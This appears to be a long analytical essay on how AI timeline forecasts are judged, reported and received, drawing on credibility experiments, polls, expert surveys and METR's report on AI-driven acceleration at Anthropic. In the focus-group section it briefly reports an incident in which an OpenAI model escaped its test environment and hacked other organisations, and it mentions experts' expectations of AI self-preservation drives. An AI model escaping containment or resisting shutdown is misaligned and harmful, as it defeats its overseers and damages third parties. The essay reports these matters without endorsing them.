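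Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction has caused hype or investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think it is simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development then made people worry. They also note that many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, such as academics, did not share the executives' financial interests. Uuk, a co-author, has a position in this dispute because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Still, people who claim that talk of extinction drives hype or investment have not supplied the evidence their claim needs.

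Their reply works better for warnings of extinction than for short timelines. A warning that a product might kill people would attract few investors, whereas "AI will do your researchers' jobs by 2028" is close to a sales pitch. A sales pitch can still be true, so readers should give it little weight rather than believe the opposite. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an executive would announce that AGI is near if it were, and a 90% chance if it were not. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was near should then raise that to about 21% after hearing the announcement.

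People can also correct for a bias when they know its direction. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked participants to value hypothetical used cars, using estimates from people who had examined them. These people differed in how much they knew about cars and in whether they were friends of the buyer, the seller or neither. A sensible buyer who hears a high price from the seller's friend will offer somewhat less. If the seller's friend says the brakes are bad, she should pay attention, especially if he is a mechanic.

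An AI executive who predicts AGI within two years is making a claim that serves his own interest. Hubinger and Marks were working on safety at Anthropic when they warned that AI could kill everyone, which is closer to speaking against their own interest. But Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes such dangers seriously, so their warnings may not harm it much. A researcher who told the public that his company's progress had stalled would be speaking more clearly against his employer's interest, and would deserve more belief for it.

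Employees' private statements are also relevant to the marketing objection. The AI Futures Project reported that some company researchers whom it respects had stated their short timelines "both in public and in private discussions". If the forecasts were only marketing, the researchers would probably drop them in private. The report is second-hand and covers only people the group chose to mention, but it suggests that the researchers believe what they say. They may still have a knowledge bias, which they share with many of the colleagues who have left.

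Former employees therefore have the clearest advantage on subjects an employer would want to suppress, such as broken promises or skipped tests, while current employees have the advantage on the pace of progress if they can speak candidly.

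## How hearing a forecast changes public opinion

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, political scientists at the University of California, Merced, and Syracuse University, ran an experiment that varied the date of a forecast, unlike the classic experiments on credibility, which varied the speaker. Their article in *The Journal of Politics* provides the most direct evidence so far of how timeline forecasts affect the people who hear them.

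### One forecast with three dates

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many occupations, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The text said this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received no date.

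Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would disappear, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their opinions on policies including limits on automation, money for retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, employed or not).

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports in its abstract that shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or more supportive of the policies in the study. An earlier date might have been expected to cause more alarm, because psychologists have proposed that people think about near events more concretely than distant ones. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

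When each group was compared separately with the control group, only the 2060 group worried significantly more about job loss. In UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang suggested that a distant date may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. But they acknowledge that their study did not test credibility.

Their suggestion is plausible. Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed Swedes later that year and found that only a minority expected machines ever to do every job as well as people. Most of that minority thought it would take more than 20 years. Someone with similar views could accept a forecast for 2060 quite easily, but would have to change their mind a great deal to accept one for 2026.

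Chance could also explain the result. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, and a difference between two of them had to exceed roughly 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. (The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) Pooling the three forecast groups lowers the threshold to about 0.09. Suppose the forecasts raised worry by these invented amounts:

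| Group | Rise in worry over the control group, in standard deviations | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.08 | No |
| 2030 | 0.09 | No |
| 2060 | 0.13 | Yes |
| All three pooled | 0.10 | Yes |

These numbers reproduce the published pattern, but the 2060 group is only 0.05 above the 2026 group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the difference between the two effects is not significant. The 2060 forecast may therefore have no distinct effect to explain.

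ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the worry was about losing a job within the next decade. This makes the credibility explanation a little harder to accept, because a forecast that AI will replace workers in 2060 gives people no obvious reason to fear for their jobs before 2034. If the effect is real, the text may have reminded people of a danger, and they may have paid little attention to the year.

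In a follow-up experiment, researchers could ask participants how believable they found the date and attribute the forecast to a named person, since Menon and Zhang's text mentioned only experts. Their participants read one text and answered questions once, so the experiment can't show how seeing such forecasts every week affects people. It is also nearly three years old, and "within two years" may sound more believable now than it did in March 2024.

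If the result applies to news stories, printing a forecaster's most likely year instead of the median probably has little effect on how much readers worry about AI. The mistake could still affect whether they believe the forecaster once that year has passed.

### How the university reported the study

The press release contradicts both the abstract and itself. Its third paragraph says that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, and a picture caption repeats the claim. Further down, the release says that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about distant ones, and that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Someone who reads only the beginning will come away thinking that near dates frighten people more, though the later passage may suggest that distant dates do.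 The press office probably confused the effect of reading any forecast with the effect of reading an earlier one.

The headline has a different problem. It begins "People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI", which is a claim about how much people worry, but the experiment tested whether a text changed how much they worried. Someone who was already terrified, read about 2026 and remained exactly as terrified would count as evidence of no effect. Many people do worry. In a Quinnipiac University poll two years later, 30% feared that AI would make their own jobs obsolete, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*

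ScienceBlog went further than the university, saying Americans would "shrug" at a forecast of two years and were not worried about either date. The title of Menon and Zhang's paper, "Future Shock or Future Shrug?", had encouraged this framing. ScienceBlog's article did include the study's main limitations.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics such as Timnit Gebru argue that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

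Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines on a single theme, each with its opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another about its immediate dangers to society, and a third about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in theme but not in tone or political slant.

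Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened.

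The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines, compared with no headlines. A dash means the experiment did not use that question.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
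| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi corrected these results for the number of hypotheses they tested, which makes each result harder to count as significant. They had registered 69 in advance, and without the correction, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if every effect were zero.

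The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The average answer rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, the same as if 28 out of every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest had not moved. That is a modest effect, though perhaps as much as anyone should expect from five headlines. In the third experiment, participants also answered on a ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31 and not significant after the correction.

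The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The third experiment had more participants, each of whom rated every statement, and it showed no such fall. Most of the other estimates show concern about immediate harm rising slightly. On this evidence, reading about extinction doesn't make individuals care less about biased or misused AI.

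The critics could reply that they were worried about distracting institutions such as parliaments, which have limited time to debate AI laws, and newspapers, which have limited space on the front page. A person filling in a survey can give every danger a high rating. Asking people to rank the dangers would be a better test because it forces them to choose. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings in their earlier experiments but based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. Even rankings by the public would not show how legislators or research funders respond to the same headlines.

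Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened, which is strange because a threat to humanity's existence should score higher than biased software. Perhaps people don't use a ten-point scale to compare such different things. If so, the ratings are more useful for comparing groups than for measuring how seriously people take extinction.

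The headline of the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is a fair description of one finding. The text also reports that headlines about extinction increased fear of catastrophe.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a public lecture event at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and they became more likely to agree that it should be a global priority. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from being asked twice among other worried people. The attendees had chosen to hear about AI risk, and their average estimate beforehand was already far above the 5% median that AI researchers gave in 2023, so the event mostly strengthened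 existing beliefs.

### Warnings from executives and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which the research firm tested messages about AI risk on Americans. The groups met on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, and consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a script to show which passages they like or dislike.

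In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build the technology, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked other organisations. The firm reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" on both groups. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

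It makes sense that an incident would persuade people who distrust executives. Someone who hears a warning from Altman has to judge his knowledge and motives, but an account of a model that has already hacked someone requires less trust. Even without an opinion about when AGI will arrive, people can conclude that companies are losing control of what they have built.

But these focus groups are weak evidence that the incident itself made the difference. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. In the new version, it openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive, and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. News about the incident was also spreading between the two rounds. A fair test would randomly assign people, in the same week, to scripts that differed only in the passage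 about the incident.

Focus groups are too small to represent the country, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their average dial scores. Engagious is a commercial firm, and its summary recommends a "compelling narrative" for safety rules, so its purpose was to find a message that works. The findings may still be right, but academic researchers with the same aim would have to publish enough for other people to check them.

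In the July round, participants supported six proposed policies, such as government tests of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. They had other reasons to want regulation, including concerns about jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. Advocates of such rules may therefore not need to convince the public of any particular date. Menon and Zhang likewise found that a nearer date didn't increase support for the policies they asked about.

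None of these studies used a former insider as the speaker, so the effect of that label on a forecast is still untested.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, concern about AI was common in the United States. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including majorities of both parties, and 8% too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

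Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 35% who were only somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Most timeline forecasts that end in catastrophe involve AI agents acting on their own.

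The same poll may help explain the cool response to executives in the July focus groups. Only 24% of respondents had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Yet 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Many people who distrust these leaders evidently still want protection from the dangers they describe.

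People can be very concerned about AI without thinking about it much. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of the two issues most important to them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who did both. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter may care a good deal about a third or fourth issue, and its "could" is weaker than the "likely" that voters chose. Some respondents may have called extinction likely to express a general dislike of AI, and others may have thought that no politician could do anything about it.

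A story may persuade people that AI is dangerous without making it an issue they vote on, as the distinction between framing and agenda-setting implies.

### Why polls cannot show that coverage caused the worry

News organisations quickly connected the polls with warnings from the industry. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presented a Politico poll as evidence that most Americans were "buying" AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". The phrase only places the poll after the warnings, but many readers will infer that the warnings caused the concern. Even Quinnipiac's announcement began with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

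A single poll can't show any change, let alone its cause. Repeated polls can show change when the wording stays the same, and several of these questions have a history:

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026; 53%, September 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| AI will make my own job obsolete | 21%, April 2025 | 30%, March 2026 |
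| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46%, April 2023 | 43%, November 2023 |

The first three rows are from Quinnipiac. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported the 11-point rise in the first row. The last row combines YouGov respondents who said they were very or somewhat concerned.

Opinion of AI clearly worsened between April 2025 and March 2026, but much else changed in that time besides the number of frightening forecasts. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults had used a major AI tool by 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. Tens of millions of people could now judge AI from their own experience, such as getting a wrong answer or having a chatbot do part of their job. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026)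 notes that by the time of the autumn polls, data centres had become an issue in major election races and company leaders were calling for a slowdown. Americans are also more sceptical of AI than people in most other countries, and experts attribute this partly to the lack of a clear public account of how AI will benefit the country, according to Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans' Skepticism of AI* (2026).

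Public worry about AI can also lead to more coverage, because it gives editors a reason to commission stories about AI's dangers. Coverage and worry will then rise together even if the stories persuade nobody. McCombs and Shaw faced the same problem in their study of Chapel Hill voters. An experiment avoids it because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. A national poll has no control group, because almost everyone in the country has had the chance to see the same headlines.

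The timing of changes in the polls also doesn't fit a simple account in which shorter timelines make the public more pessimistic about AI. *AI 2027* appeared just before Quinnipiac's poll of April 2025. Over the following year, several of the most prominent stories about its authors reported that they had moved their dates later, yet the share of Americans who expected more harm than good rose by 11 points. Between March and September 2026, the forecasters moved their dates earlier and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew a great deal of attention, but the share fell by two points, which could be sampling error. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because someone can expect chatbots to make daily life worse without having heard of a timeline forecast.

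YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. By 20 November, after the statement on extinction and months of coverage, the figures were 18% and 25% among 1,989 adults. Concern did not rise between the two polls, as it should have if headlines about extinction steadily increased fear of it. The letter may already have raised concern by April, but there is no way to tell without a poll from before the letter.

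British figures from the same year seem to support the opposite conclusion. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden rise, after six years of asking, in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. YouGov called this "no surprise", given the headlines about extinction. That is a reasonable guess, especially because the rise was sudden. But 2023 was also the first full year in which the public could use ChatGPT, so both the product and the warnings were new.

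American workers' concern about losing their job or some of their hours to AI has stayed level in YouGov's polls, even as the public's opinion of AI has become more negative in other ways. The share who were concerned was 35% in July 2023 and March 2024, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in a later poll. Concern about jobs becoming obsolete rose by nine points in Quinnipiac's polls, but these covered a later period and worded the question differently. Journalists could find a poll to support a story about either growing fear or public calm.

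The Annenberg Public Policy Center's AI survey (2026) put the same core questions to about 1,300 members of an online panel in February and March and again to about 1,300 in June and July. When the same people answer both times, researchers can see who changed their mind and could ask what each person had read in between. But people choose their own news, and those who read about AI forecasts may already be growing more worried. To measure the effect of coverage, researchers would have to send real stories about timelines to a randomly chosen part of such a panel for several weeks, then compare their opinions with the rest of the panel's a month after the stories stopped.

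## How AI researchers and forecasters respond to short timelines

Menon and Zhang's participants could do little to check whether AI might replace workers in 2026 or 2060. AI researchers and professional forecasters can study the arguments for a short timeline and measurements of what AI systems can do, and ask people at AI companies what they are seeing. Arguments alone seem to change few experts' minds, and measurements change more. But the largest effect, in November 2026, came from a measurement that outsiders mostly had to take on trust.

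### Four readings for AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people who worked in machine learning or had published on it, most of them authors of papers at a leading AI conference. About 10% replied, which gave a sample of 111. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these:

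| Statement | Share who agreed | Academics' average | Safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |

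Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that we could turn it off, and that the risks were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. But the clusters overlap a good deal. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% of respondents agreed both that AGI was too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

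The statement behind the 42% combines a date with a judgement about what deserves worry, so the figure is not a timeline forecast. Two people who both expect AGI in 2045 could answer differently. The safety researchers' averages are also less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Each is a multiple of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people, and most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey.

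People who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation for one key term was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who think the danger is remote have little reason to learn the terms.

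After rating the statements, each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. The texts were an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a summary of the case for concern by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about technologies other than AI, and a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. When respondents rated the statements again, they were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant. Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing.

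Field takes the small changes as support for the idea that experts hold robust worldviews and resist changing them, but the sample is too small to show this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. Answers to a typical statement varied by about 1.2 points, so a difference between two groups' averages would have to be about 0.7 points to be statistically significant. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading lowers that threshold somewhat. Hoes and Gilardi needed thousands of participants to detect a shift of 0.28 points on a similar scale. Field would probably have missed the effect of Aschenbrenner's essay even if it had moved experts twice as much as the headlines in that study moved the public.

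The written comments show more clearly why some experts were unmoved. One compared forecasts based on "OOM-level improvements" (growth by factors of ten) to Kurzweil's. Another objected that the same kind of extrapolation would eventually predict transistors too small to be physically possible. Both rejected the inference from a trend to a date, which is the central step in most arguments for short timelines.

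### Larger surveys, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This fits Field's finding that only 27% expected existing methods to be enough. The AAAI answers date from early 2025 and don't show how soon the researchers expected AGI, since someone who thinks a new method is necessary may expect that method within a few years.

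The Forecasting Research Institute surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so its panel can show whether experts change their minds. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question repeated from the summer of 2025 was about how important AI would be by 2040, although the title refers to timelines. Panellists answered it on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

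| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The experts' forecasts moved by a fifth of a level over nine months of rapid progress. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, perhaps because they started lower or because they revise their forecasts often.

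The panel used a demanding standard for AGI. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that a commercially available system could do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's estimate was 80%. If it happened, the median expected year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

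A headline that gave 2050 as the experts' median would leave out the "if". For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance among the futures in which it happens has to reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. That point falls between 2050 and 2065, probably in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the published figures are medians of separate answers.)

Panellists also forecast how long a task AI can complete with an 80% success rate, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the experts'.

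The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected them by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than six months at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was using in April. The experts evidently expected the trend to slow sharply, though events during the survey gave them some reason to reconsider. The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, so the survey does not show how most experts reacted to it.

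Individual forecasters have revised their forecasts in response to the same measurements. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. By early March METR had estimated that a newly released model could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The estimate she was responding to was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

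Measurements can also be evidence against a short timeline. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. He had previously found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. If they had been right, AI might have been completing eight-hour tasks by August.

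### METR's report from inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

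The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 they rose by about 29, as 凤凰网 reported. METR put the ratio at 1.9, so Anthropic had made roughly two years of its earlier progress in one year. The other estimates are less certain:

| What METR estimated | Result |
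|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Overall improvement on well-specified tasks | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| Share of the current speed-up that comes from AI | perhaps 80%, a guess |

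The first interval is too narrow to reflect all of METR's uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

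METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the speed-up that began in late 2025. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered at first, but that AI accounted for most of the speed-up a year later. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though staff described "signs of life".

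If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 times, which by the same calculation means AI alone raised it to only 1.24 times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 times that year. METR's stated uncertainty therefore ranges from a speed-up that a well-informed outsider already expected to a much larger one.

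Readers cannot narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

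The first news stories were fairly careful. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press on the redactions, disagreements within METR's team and the possibility that the speed-up applied only to tasks a computer can grade. Their story gave no date for AGI, and neither did METR's public report. Two weeks later, the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) cited experts as saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That date came from forecasters who had read the report.

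### Who changed their forecasts

One outside researcher had described in advance what such a finding would mean. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, called a fourfold gain very unlikely but estimated that it would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Learning that the gain was real would have moved the author's median forecast for Automated Coder (AC) from four years away to about 1.3 years. METR's central figures imply almost exactly that 1.75-fold speedup, so by the author's reasoning the timeline should have become much shorter.

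Cotra reacted strongly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She had not worked on it or seen the unredacted version. She argued that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in the effective work of researchers:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, their rate of improvement has to rise by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three.
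2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra found that this agreed surprisingly well with her own estimate, but the polls are weak confirmation because staff voted with emoji in a workplace chat, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Her estimate also squares the algorithmic speed-up to get the increase in labour, which magnifies any error in the speed-up. A speed-up of 1.5 would imply 2.25 times the labour, and a speed-up of 3 would imply 9 times.

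The AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) into 2027, naming METR's report as its biggest single source. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. Paul Christiano also gave more alarming estimates in the following days.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) of the research group Forethought separated two conclusions that others tended to combine. He thought the evidence strongly favoured an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately supported the idea that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. For that to happen, better AI has to do much more research work, the extra work has to be useful even without more computing power, and that work has to produce even better AI.

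METR's findings supported the first link. They also counted against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, although a shortage could still develop later. Davidson pointed out that sceptics can't easily dismiss all the links at once, because if AI did not cause the faster progress, something else made progress easier, and that strengthens the third link. Six days later, a revised version of *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) added the condition "If we take the METR report at face value".

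Other people changed their forecasts less or changed them back. Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with it. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is subtitled "people are updating too quickly". In late November, Ege Erdil still gave AI only about a 20% chance of outdoing any human expert before 2029. No one has surveyed a representative group of experts since the report, so the public reactions come mainly from people who write about timelines and had a reason to respond at once.

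### Evidence that was already public

Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own forecast, and thought that anyone who made major ones had been wrong for months. "Were you not paying attention?" he asked, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a document Anthropic published with a new model six weeks earlier had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which made him slightly less bullish than the AI Futures Project, even though he had changed his mind sooner.

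He has a good case. Outsiders could tell that progress had sped up without access to Anthropic. Epoch AI, the research group that designed the original index, had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

But showing that AI progress has sped up doesn't show that AI caused the speedup. The second finding would matter more for forecasts, because better AI could then speed up progress further. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier outside assessment, estimated that AI made engineering at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research, which also needs computing power. That reasoning was sound, but the estimate may have failed because one of its inputs was too low. Mowshowitz also concedes that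 the released models alone could support the argument that there was one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in the trend. METR's report added scores for internal models, which made that argument harder to defend.

How much forecasters should have changed their forecasts in November depends on what they believed in October. The AI Futures Project had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as 1.7 times at less than 4%, so it would have been unreasonable for the group not to change its forecast after such a surprise. Mowshowitz's complaint is really about that low initial estimate, and the group's failure to find the fault in its model suggests that he was right.

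### Why an evaluator was more persuasive than the companies

Outsiders had reasons to discount what AI companies told them. Anthropic had predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that events would clearly falsify that prediction by the middle of the year. METR's report is not enough to support the prediction, because AI that helps researchers try more ideas is still far from AI that can replace them.

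METR had also criticised Anthropic's evidence before, which makes its later acceptance of some of that evidence more believable. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had also not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its earlier view.

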